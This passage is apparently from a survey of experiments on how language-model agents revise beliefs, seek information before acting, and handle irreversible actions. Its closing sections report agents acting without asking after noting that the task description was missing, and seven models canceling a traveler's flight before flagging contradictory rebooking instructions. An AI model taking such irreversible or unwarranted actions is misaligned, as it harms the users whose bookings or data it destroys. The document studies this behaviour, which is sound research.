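If c is no greater than δ, the agent can therefore leave every persistent action for later without losing anything. It only needs to consider the expiring actions and moving on to the next stage. For the widget factory, δ is the quasi-option value of 227 and c is 55, so the test gives the correct answer, which is to wait.

If c is greater than δ, the test is inconclusive. Under a second theorem, the agent should then also consider any persistent action that is better than the best expiring one. This is nearly true by definition, and it is useful only if the agent can estimate the actions' values without solving the whole problem. Liu and colleagues estimate them with upper and lower bounds, and discard a persistent action only when the bounds show that it cannot be better.

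One test of the idea used a simulated business that orders stock on Mondays and Thursdays. A cheap supplier accepts orders only on Monday, before the demand forecast improves. A more expensive supplier accepts orders on both days and charges the same price on each. All orders arrive the following Monday. Postponing an order from the expensive supplier costs nothing (c is zero), so the business can safely leave those orders until Thursday.

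Liu and colleagues trained one set of programs that could order from either supplier on Monday and another that could not use the expensive supplier until Thursday. Both used the same reinforcement learning method, which improves a policy by trial and error in simulation. Over ten training runs and 200 test cases, the restricted programs earned 132.5 more on average (95 percent confidence interval 56.6 to 213.0). When the business could order every day, the gain was 214.6.

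These results show that the programs had trouble discovering within their training budget that they should wait. They do not measure the value of waiting. The unrestricted programs could also have waited until Thursday, so a perfect learner would have gained nothing from the restriction. A simulation of cash transfers between five accounts supports this interpretation. The restriction raised the trained programs' returns by 117.7, but a conventional planning program made the same transfers with or without it and outperformed the trained programs in both cases. With ten accounts, the restriction improved even the planner's result, by 10.0. Part of the five-account gain came from differences in how the programs encoded their choices, since the gain fell to 53.9 when Liu and colleagues made the encodings more alike.

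Waiting stops being free if the expensive supplier adds a surcharge to each unit ordered on Thursday. Liu and colleagues varied this surcharge in a version where the cheap supplier also had less capacity. They calculated that always waiting until Thursday to order from the expensive supplier remains optimal up to a surcharge of about 0.539. Above that, the business should sometimes order from it on Monday.

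A rule that is no longer optimal can still help an imperfect learner. At a surcharge of 1, always waiting reduced the best achievable return by 2.6 on average, yet programs trained under that rule earned 209.9 more than unrestricted ones. This advantage disappeared at higher surcharges. Programs that used the bounds to keep potentially valuable Monday orders did slightly worse than the always-wait programs at surcharges of 0 and 0.5, but better from 1 upward, earning 22.3 more at a surcharge of 3.

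## Experiments on how language models revise their beliefs

Waiting for evidence helps an agent only if it will then use the evidence well. Nobody builds language models to conditionalize, so researchers have to measure how their credences change. They can test for the martingale property, which requires a model's current credence to equal the credence it expects to have later. Suppose a model gives some claims a credence of 0.9 and others 0.1, and further thought moves the first group to 0.95 and the second to 0.05 on average. A model that could foresee these changes should already have made them. The change is +0.05 at 0.9 and −0.05 at 0.1, so its slope against the initial credence is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125.

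However, a nonzero slope can come from either faulty revision or miscalibrated starting credences. The martingale property concerns the change an agent expects by its own credences, while an experimenter can observe only the average change that occurs. Suppose 70 percent of the claims a model puts at 0.9 are true, as are 30 percent of those it puts at 0.1, and the model then learns the truth about each. It revises perfectly, but its average credence falls to 0.7 in the first group and rises to 0.3 in the second. The slope is −0.5 because the starting credences were overconfident. Underconfident ones would produce a positive slope.

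### Early tests with coins

In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested models that are now several generations old, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model 50 tosses of a simulated coin that landed heads 30, 50 or 70 percent of the time, and had the model continue the sequence. The tosses the model generates carry no information about the coin, so its average prediction for a distant toss should equal its prediction for the next one.

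Most models stayed within the range that a Bayesian program would produce when they generated 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100. In a second task, which used 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it in a task about invented patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease.

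Falck and colleagues illustrate the danger with a drug company that uses a model to fill in the results of 50 patients it has not yet treated. The model's forecast for a patient could then depend on how many simulated patients it had generated first. But they also accept that long sequences are a harsh test, because a model with a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each toss has a 63 percent chance of going wrong at least once in 100 tosses.

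### Entrenchment during reasoning

*Martingale Score* moved the test from coins to questions that people might really ask. Its score is the estimated slope β₁ in the regression

later credence − earlier credence = β₀ + β₁ × earlier credence + error.

The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and an AI conference, where the model had to decide from the abstract and reviews whether to accept a paper. The six models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, and was given no special instructions, told to consider that it might be wrong, or told to argue only for its existing belief.

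When models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and question type had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. Each score covers a single reasoning step, so the effect can build up over several steps. If two claims start at 0.4 and 0.6 and the score stays at 0.103, five steps widen the gap from 0.20 to about 0.33.

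Telling a model to be critical of its own opinion barely helped. The average entrenchment score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Telling a model to argue one side raised the average only to 0.082. DeepSeek R1 showed less entrenchment than the other models. Debate reduced entrenchment overall, and in forecasting none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero. In paper reviewing, however, 13 of the 18 debate scores were higher than the matching scores for step-by-step reasoning.

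The forecasting results are evidence against reading a positive Martingale Score as harmless, with reasoning rightly strengthening first credences that were too cautious. The paper measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50 percent. Set-ups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those with a Martingale Score of 0.04 did worse. The paper calls the effect causal, but the evidence is a correlation across set-ups. The paper did not establish the same link for paper reviews.

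The score also may not measure the beliefs of the model that wrote the reasoning. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a credence after each step. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of other models (correlations of 0.75 to 0.78) and of two people (0.88 and 0.72). But it was instructed to give its own probability as an independent observer, so the score tracks how the reasoning would change a reader's beliefs.

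### Overreaction to new data

The models in that study received no new facts while they reasoned. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* gave five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, real results to learn from. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of experiments, such as combinations of chemicals for a reaction, and then saw how well each had worked. A judge model read the reasoning and estimated the first model's credence that each ingredient belonged to the best combination.

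The slope here was negative, which indicates overreaction. The study also used a test from the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. If the uncertainty of a credence p is defined as p(1 − p), a Bayesian agent's expected squared movement in credence must equal the expected fall in its uncertainty. For the folder agent awaiting a reply that is right 90 percent of the time, both equal 0.085. The language models' squared movement was larger than the fall in their uncertainty.

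Both tests indicated overreaction in every round, and it persisted when the researchers replaced the chemical names with unrelated words such as car models and trees. Credences moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones. Poor initial guesses could explain some of this, since correcting them also produces a negative slope. They are less likely to explain the overreaction in later rounds, when data had already replaced most of the initial guess.

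Measurement error can also look like overreaction. Suppose a model's credence stays at 0.5 but the judge reads it at random as 0.4 or 0.6. A reading of 0.4 will then tend to precede a rise, and a reading of 0.6 a fall. The study corrected for this by relating each change to the reading one round earlier, whose error should be independent. For a simulated Bayesian agent with noisy readings, the correction moved the slope from −0.035 to 0.002. *Martingale Score* did not make this correction, but independent errors would have made its positive scores too low, so they can't explain the entrenchment it found.

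The two results are compatible, since models can grow more confident in a view through reasoning alone and still give too much weight to new data. An older experiment suggests that they also respond to material that should not affect them. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting text. On science questions, a helpful passage raised GPT-3.5's average stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.94, as it should. A passage about a different question lowered it to 0.71, and accuracy fell from 67 to 53 percent. On math problems, a misleading explanation raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while accuracy fell from 8 to 2 percent.

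### Drift in repeated answers

A model's credences can also shift when it only answers the same question repeatedly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer each multiple-choice question many times in a row, with their earlier answers visible. They could calculate the exact probability the model gave each option at every step. On average, these probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

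Two remedies reduced the drift, and they worked best together. One added a few "seed" answers to the prompt, which were answers the model had given independently when asked the question in the normal way. The other fine-tuned the model so that its probabilities for early answers matched those it would give a few answers later. This trains the model to hold in advance the credence it would otherwise drift toward, much as Reflection requires.

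A credence that has settled is not necessarily a better one, as Llama's accuracy shows:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 80.5% | 62.2% |

Without seeds, the model would have done much better to keep its first view than to defer to its final one. Fine-tuning with five seeds left accuracy about the same but brought confidence closer to accuracy on all three sets of questions. On CommonsenseQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.107 to 0.067. Five seeds without fine-tuning widened it to 0.197, even though they reduced the drift.

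Repeated answering probably does not count as learning. The model's own answers give it no new information about the question, so an agent that knew its own credences should not change them in response. An agent that did not know its credences could learn something from its answers, as Zollman and Dorst's coin agent could from its own betting. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that the probabilities settle because the model learns from a run of answers how uncertain it is, but that would be learning about itself rather than about the question. The drift is evidence that the model's credences depend on how somebody asks for them, but only weak evidence about how it would respond to a new fact.

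### The same credence, different revisions

Two agents with the same credence can be right to revise it differently after the same evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 may both give the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads. If they started with no view about the coin's bias, another head should move the first to 60 percent and the second to only 51 percent. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the weight of a belief as the number of observations it is worth.

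They gave models either a list of 64 tosses or a one-line summary of the number of heads and tails. The evidence is the same, so models should give it the same weight. They then selected cases in which the two versions led to estimates within 0.02 of each other, and added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary, and only Qwen3-32B treated the two versions alike.

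To calculate the weight, they fitted the later estimate to the share of heads in the old tosses and in the m new ones:

later estimate = c + a × old share + S × new share, and weight = m × a / S.

For a Bayesian agent with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64. Most of the models had weights far from 64, and their weights changed depending on whether the question was worded to ask how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads or how likely the next toss was to be heads.

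| Model | Next 100: list | Next 100: summary | Next toss: list | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models came no closer than smaller ones to giving 64 tosses a weight of 64. Li and colleagues suggest that a model reconstructs the weight of its evidence from whatever text it rereads, rather than storing a running count. Their best support for this is that three models, when allowed to reason first, wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. These models then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Among the latest commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 percent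 of the weight it gave the list.

These differences matter for an agent that shortens its records to save memory. Shortening them may leave its credence unchanged but alter how it responds to the next piece of evidence, which changes the value of waiting. Suppose the folder agent could get the owner's reply free and at once. The reply would be worth 0.76, because a reply of "not needed" would lower the agent's credence to 2.7 percent and it would delete the folder. If the agent weighted that reply at 3 to 1 instead of the correct 9 to 1, its credence would fall only to 7.7 percent. It would then archive the folder whatever the owner wrote, so the reply would be worth nothing.

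### Whether stated credences guide actions

Most of these experiments measure what a model writes, or what a judge infers from it, so a model could pass them all and still act on a different belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes testing whether a model's action helps to predict the truth once its stated credence is known. Suppose that for each of 100 folders, a model states a credence of 0.2 that someone needs it, but the model deletes mostly the ones that nobody needs. Its choices then contain information about the folders that its stated credence lacks, so the stated credence cannot be the whole belief behind those choices.

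Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a capable model's stated probability leaves out little of the information in its other answers. They asked each model 16 questions about the same case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or a player in a game is secretly the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with one hidden number, the model's degree of belief. For the strongest models, this number ranked held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. A single stated probability did over 90 percent as well as the number inferred from all the other answers. Stated probabilities were much less useful for predicting what weak models would do.

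Weak models also applied different thresholds to equivalent choices. Many needed a higher credence to act when the question described the action as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder illustrate, acted close to the threshold it was given. In the chemistry experiments, the credences that the judge read from a model's reasoning correlated at 0.76 with those implied by the experiments the model chose. Stated credences are therefore a reasonable guide to how capable models act, at least for single decisions like these.

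The probability a language model states can vary when it reasons about the same case again. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If a martingale test takes its "before" and "after" readings from separate runs, this variation could look like a response to evidence.

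### Models forecasting their own later credences

None of these tests shows whether a model can predict its own revisions. A slope of 0.1 is a pattern that an experimenter finds across many questions, and the model may have no access to it. No one seems to have published an experiment in which a language model forecasts its own later credence and then acts on the forecast. Li and colleagues listed the forecasting part, whether a model can predict how far new evidence will move its credence, as an open question in November 2026.

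The folder case suggests how such an experiment could work. Before the owner replies, the researcher would ask the model for its present credence, the probability of each reply, and the credence it expects to hold after each. A coherent model that accepted the example's numbers would give 0.2 for its present credence, 0.26 and 0.74 for the replies, and 0.692 and 0.027 for the later credences. The researcher would then show each reply to a separate copy of the model and record how its credence changed. If the forecast credences, weighted by the probability of each reply, did not average to 0.2, the model would be incoherent. If they did but the copies reached different credences, the model would have wrongly predicted how it responds to evidence. The researcher would then let the model choose whether to delete, archive or wait, to test whether it acts on its forecast and how much worse it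 does when the forecast is wrong.

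## Experiments on when language models seek information before acting

An agent that deletes the folder without asking may have made one of two mistakes. Suppose the owner's reply would be fully reliable, and the evidence supports a 20 percent probability that somebody needs the folder, which is high enough that the agent should wait for the reply. If the agent misreads the evidence and puts the probability at only 0.5 percent, deleting is the best choice given that estimate, and better calibration would help. If it puts the probability at 20 percent and deletes the folder anyway, the mistake is in how it acts on its estimate, which better calibration would not fix.

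### When the model has the probabilities

One way to separate the two faults is to supply the estimate. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) did this in *Calibrate-Then-Act* with a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can commit to a box or first check whether a box holds the prize, but each check multiplies its final reward by a discount factor.

Suppose the boxes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Committing to the first is worth 0.6. If the discount factor is 0.8, checking it before committing is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.736, because the agent should check a second box if the first is empty. If the factor is 0.5, checking is worth only 0.45, so the agent should commit at once.

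Ding and colleagues gave 100 of these games to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and compared its choices with a reference policy.

| What the model had | Games matching the reference | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither probabilities nor time to reason | 11% | 0.441 |
| Time to reason only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Both | 94% | 0.625 |
| Reference policy | 100% | 0.649 |

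The 23 percent is not evidence of bad judgment, since no agent could follow the policy without knowing the probabilities. The rise from 20 to 94 percent is more informative, because it shows that the model could use the probabilities well, but only if it reasoned first. (The reference policy, as Ding and colleagues state it, commits only when a box's probability exceeds the discount factor. This is not quite optimal with three boxes. At a factor of 0.65, it would check the first box in the example, which is worth 0.585, instead of committing for 0.6.)

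In more realistic tasks, the probabilities have to be estimated. Ding and colleagues had the same model answer obscure factual questions, with the option of searching first for a smaller reward. The model got 22.6 percent right when it never searched and 57.8 percent right when it always did. If a correct answer earns 1 without searching and half that after a search, the expected reward from searching is about 0.29, so the model should search unless it is at least 29 percent likely to know the answer already.

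The model could not judge this well, because its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues rescaled its confidence using other questions, which reduced the gap to 3 points, and put the rescaled figure in the prompt. The model then adapted much better to the penalty for searching, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

In a third task, the model wrote code to read a data file. It had to guess the file's format from its name, but it could test parts of the format first. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, regardless of the relative penalties for tests and failed code. Ding and colleagues then also gave it format probabilities from a small trained predictor. With these, it sometimes skipped the tests when the penalty for failed code was low, and its reward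 rose from 0.259 to 0.268. In both tasks, better estimates changed the model's behavior more than its reward.

### Finding the facts that matter

Those agents knew what they were uncertain about, but people who ask for help often leave out facts without mentioning that anything is missing. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether models find such facts. In each of its 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling rides or assigning nurses, the agent receives a request and incomplete records, and a simulated operator knows the rest. The agent knows that its first plan will count, so it should ask before planning. The operator answers specific questions, such as when vehicle 1 must return, but not general ones like "any other constraints?"

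A solver calculates how much each missing fact could matter. It gives every plan a loss from 0, for the best possible plan, to 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out or that is at least as bad. Then

regret of a fact = min over plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not).

If the regret is zero, the same plan is best whatever the answer, so there is no reason to ask. In a task about blending candy, learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret is zero. Learning the price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret of not asking is 0.093.

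A fact's regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In a ride-scheduling task, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of zero by itself, but 0.141 once the agent knows the other missing facts.

Unlike expected value, regret does not depend on how likely a fact is. An agent could reasonably skip a question about an event that would ruin its plan but almost never happens. But a fact with zero regret is not worth asking about however likely it is, provided the rest of the problem is as the solver assumed. Tang and colleagues therefore gave many of the relevant facts "twins", which sound equally important but leave the best plan unchanged. They then counted how many facts of each kind the models had learned before submitting their first plan.

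| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

Between 58 and 98 percent of the first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5 to 28 percent when the models had all the facts. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on the eight easiest tasks, which only required it to choose from a short list of plans. Its average loss on those tasks was 0.18. On 17 large tasks, it asked an average of 11.2 questions per task but learned 37 percent of the relevant facts and 39 percent of the twins.

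Tang and colleagues did not calculate how well an ideal questioner would do. The operator can send only 15 messages, and an agent guessing which of many vehicles has a new schedule will miss some facts however well it reasons. So better questions could not close the whole gap between 0.60 and 0.03. The comparison with twins is better evidence of a fault. The models could run a solver, so they could have tested which changes would alter their plan and asked about those first. But each model attempted each task only once, so the small preferences for relevant facts are uncertain.

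The agents did better after the operator rejected a plan, but this was partly because the rejection itself showed that something was wrong. Replies can also supply the correcting fact, though human operators in 79 sessions left it out of 43 percent of their replies to a wrong plan. A language model with no special calibration left it out of 7 percent. Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to make their simulated operator less forthcoming. Tests with more helpful simulated users may overstate how well an agent can manage without asking.

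### Calculating the value of a question

Another approach is to have a program calculate what each question is worth, using estimates from the model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, do this in four steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is.
3. It imagines receiving each answer and revises its probabilities.
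4. The program calculates the value of information from these estimates and subtracts the cost of asking.

The agent asks the question with the highest result, or acts if none is above zero.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prepared questions with a fixed set of answers. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The method at least matched the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each task and cost. With Gemini on the animal and disease tasks, the results were:

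| Cost per question | Calculated value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest cost, the best policy was to ask nothing. The method still asked questions and did worse as a result. An exact calculation would not do worse on average, so the method probably overestimated the value of asking. The third step may be one cause, because nothing forces the imagined posteriors to average to the prior. Suppose the folder agent imagined that a reply of "not needed" would lower its credence to 1 percent instead of 2.7 percent. It would then value the reply at 2.15 instead of 0.76. Since the delay costs 1, it would wait when it should archive the folder. A model that overreacts to new data could easily make this mistake.

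*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method in which the model also writes the questions. The model proposes several interpretations of a request and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. To estimate a question's value, it picks an interpretation at random according to these weights, writes the answer a user who meant that would give, and updates the weights. It then chooses an action and scores the result. The program subtracts a penalty, which in one set of tests depended on the length of the messages.

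REVOIR also counts what the agent could learn by acting, if the user can correct the result. When corrections take little effort, the agent can make a first attempt instead of asking a clarifying question. In tests on ambiguous questions with Llama-3.1-8B, allowing corrections increased the total number of clarifying questions and corrections for every other method but reduced it for REVOIR.

In a simulated kitchen, an agent had to prepare meals for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a policy of always asking. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005 in this test, so REVOIR must have stopped asking mainly because it estimated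 that more questions would help little.

A question can reduce uncertainty without improving a decision. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's intention were about as accurate as REVOIR on the ambiguous questions, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. More reasoning did not replace REVOIR's calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions above low reasoning effort, and its answers did not consistently improve.

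Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss facts that matter only in combination, like the ride limit in Ask2Decide. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also relied on simulated users. REVOIR considers only interpretations that the model has proposed, so if the right one is missing, it may not ask.

### Handing a task to a stronger model

An agent can also get help from a more capable model. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, considers a weak model that works through a task in T steps and can hand it over at any point. Let B be the probability that the weak model will succeed and q the probability that the strong one will. A wrong answer costs L, handing over costs γ, and each further step by the weak model costs κ. If the choice at step t were now or never, the weak model should hand over when

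B < q − γ/L + (T − t) × κ/L.

Shaikh's simulation uses 40 steps, q = 0.9, L = 1, γ = 0.15 and κ = 0.002. With these values, this threshold falls from 0.83 after the first step to 0.75 at the end. Because the weak model starts with a 60 percent chance of success, the rule hands over 62 percent of tasks after the first step.

But the agent can also wait, since another step costs only 0.002 and provides more evidence about whether the weak model will succeed. If B turns out to be high, the agent can then avoid asking for help. The optimal policy therefore hands over early only if B is below about 0.02 to 0.08, and applies the threshold of 0.75 only at the last step. It gets 96.0 percent of answers right at a computing cost of 0.111 per task, compared with 93.4 percent at 0.129 for a rule that ignores the option to wait.

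The policy depends on a good estimate of B. Shaikh proves that, at the now-or-never threshold, the expected loss from using an estimate is at most L times its average distance from the true B. In the simulation, when 30 percent of the weak model's failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the model asked for help in 37 percent of tasks instead of 47 percent.

Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 coding tasks. The weak model (1.5 billion parameters) solved 62.3 percent alone, and the strong model (7 billion) solved 80.9 percent. A separate statistical model estimated B from the probabilities the weak model assigned to its own words as it wrote. With a fixed threshold, the system handed 37 percent of tasks to the strong model, on average 29 percent of the way through. It solved 74.7 percent of tasks while generating 2 percent fewer tokens (pieces of words) than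 the weak model alone. When the system decided only after the weak model had finished, it needed 41 percent more tokens than the weak model alone to solve 75 percent. These figures understate the computation that handing over requires, because they count tokens from the two models equally, even though the larger model uses more computation per token. The test shows that stopping early can save work, but it did not use the optimal policy, so it does not measure how much the better thresholds would add.

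### Reasoning against a deadline

Reasoning for longer also loses value through delay. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) measured this loss with simulated laboratory samples. Claude Haiku 5.5 saw some measurements and could accept the sample, reject it or continue working on it. Accepting was worth about 1 if the sample was good and −1 if it was bad, and rejecting was worth about 0. The researchers could calculate the best choice exactly.

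The first analysis did not count the time taken to answer. Over 1,200 decisions, Haiku's choices were worth on average 0.268 less than the best choice when it answered directly, and 0.057 less when it reasoned briefly. More reasoning brought no detectable further gain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to the optimum even without reasoning, falling short by 0.062.

When Haiku answered directly, 0.189 of its 0.268 shortfall came from seeking too much information, through requests to continue working on samples it should have accepted. Haiku had to infer from the durations in the prompt that there was no time for more work. Brief reasoning reduced this part of the shortfall to 0.043.

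The researchers then let Haiku only accept or reject each sample, and counted a late answer as a rejection. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the reasoned answers that arrived on time were worth about 0.05 more than rejecting, while the late ones would have been worth about 0.25 more. Reasoning was slowest on the samples where it helped most. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning would have been worth 0.53 more than rejecting, but none arrived in time.

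This makes it misleading to measure quality and speed separately. Suppose half of the answers arrive on time. The average answer is worth 0.15, so multiplying the two figures predicts a gain of 0.075 per decision. But only the on-time answers count, so the real gain is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. In general, if every answer is valid and a share s arrives on time,

overestimate = s × (1 − s) × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers).

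In the experiment, the separate figures overstated the advantage of reasoning over answering directly by 0.024 per decision (95 percent confidence interval 0.017 to 0.032). At this deadline, reasoning was less than half as valuable as answering directly, though a smaller repeat did not reproduce that ranking.

The best amount of reasoning can also depend on how busy the computer is. When Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, the share of answers produced with reasoning that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2 to 1.4 percent. They set the reasoning mode themselves, so their results show how useful reasoning is but not whether a model can tell when to stop.

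### Settling too early

An agent can also stop gathering information too soon. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a model choose which of two partners would answer arithmetic questions in each of 50 rounds. One partner was right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The model did not know these rates but could see each partner's record so far. In 30 runs each, GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B usually settled on one partner within a few rounds, often the worse one, and kept to it. A standard algorithm that favors less-tested options usually ended up choosing the better partner.

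An agent that chooses the worse partner every time gets only five fewer correct answers on average. Even a careful agent would sometimes choose the worse partner, because after 25 questions to each, the better one would have the better record only about three times in four. The models' mistake was to stop comparing partners when they still had more than 40 rounds in which to use what they learned. In larger experiments, Choi and colleagues told models to balance trying new partners against using good ones, and the models often did worse than random choice, though newer models might do better.

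However, settling early is not always a mistake. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B research the same questions repeatedly and compared its internal states across runs. Where these states were similar by the fourth step, the runs also tended to have similar lengths, largely because they had found the same evidence. But the states were about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it usually got right. Agreement between runs therefore can't show that a model stopped too early, since that depends on how valuable more evidence would have been.

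### Failures of estimation and failures of action

The clearest failures to act on uncertainty come from a test in which no agent could know what the user wanted. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through each task. The models could still see their earlier actions and ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3 percent of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7 percent in a science simulation and 94.6 percent in an online shop.

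In the household, the model acted 99.7 percent of the time when the situation suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it had carried to a shelf, and 28.9 percent of the time when it did not. Some of these actions may have been harmless, and the experiment did not set a cost for acting or asking, so it does not directly test the choices against expected value. But in some responses, the models noted that the task was missing and acted anyway, and a better estimate would not have helped in those cases.

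Liu and colleagues found a similar gap after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on examples that restated the task before each action. In one case they changed the task partway through. The model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, but it then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Most of the other evidence suggests that the main difficulty is estimation. Even a small model made nearly the best choices in the box game when it was given the probabilities, the costs and time to reason. The strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested also acted in line with their stated probabilities. Models did much worse in Ask2Decide, where they had to work out which facts might be missing and which of these would change the plan. That takes more than calibrated confidence, which may be why correcting Qwen3-8B's confidence raised its reward so little in the search task.

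Models seem most likely to fail to act on an estimate when they do not reason first or when the context suggests an obvious next step. How often the strongest models do this is unknown, because none of these studies recorded such a model's own estimates and then calculated whether those estimates justified asking.

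## Experiments on language models and irreversible actions

A model that has searched too little can usually fix this by searching again, but not after it has taken an irreversible action, so the order in which it searches and acts also matters. Suppose a traveler asks an agent to cancel her flight and book a window seat on the next one. Her current flight is worth 6 to her, the window seat is worth 10, and having no flight is worth 0. There is a 70 percent chance that a window seat is free. Canceling first has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Checking for a seat first has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, because she keeps her current flight if there is no seat. The check takes almost no effort and the agent can still cancel afterwards, so this is close to the ideal case for Good's theorem.

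### Acting first and finding the obstacle afterwards

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks in simulated software environments. In one task, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

The benchmark consists of 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the model has everything it needs and should act. The other task differs by a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools that makes acting wrong. For example, two records may disagree about which draft of a document is approved. In this second task, the model should refuse or ask a question without first taking the action at issue.

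A model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so a high score requires telling the two situations apart. A model that always acts is right only on the versions where it should act, so it scores zero. A model that always refuses also scores zero. A model that acts with probability p regardless of the content passes a pair with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25 percent.

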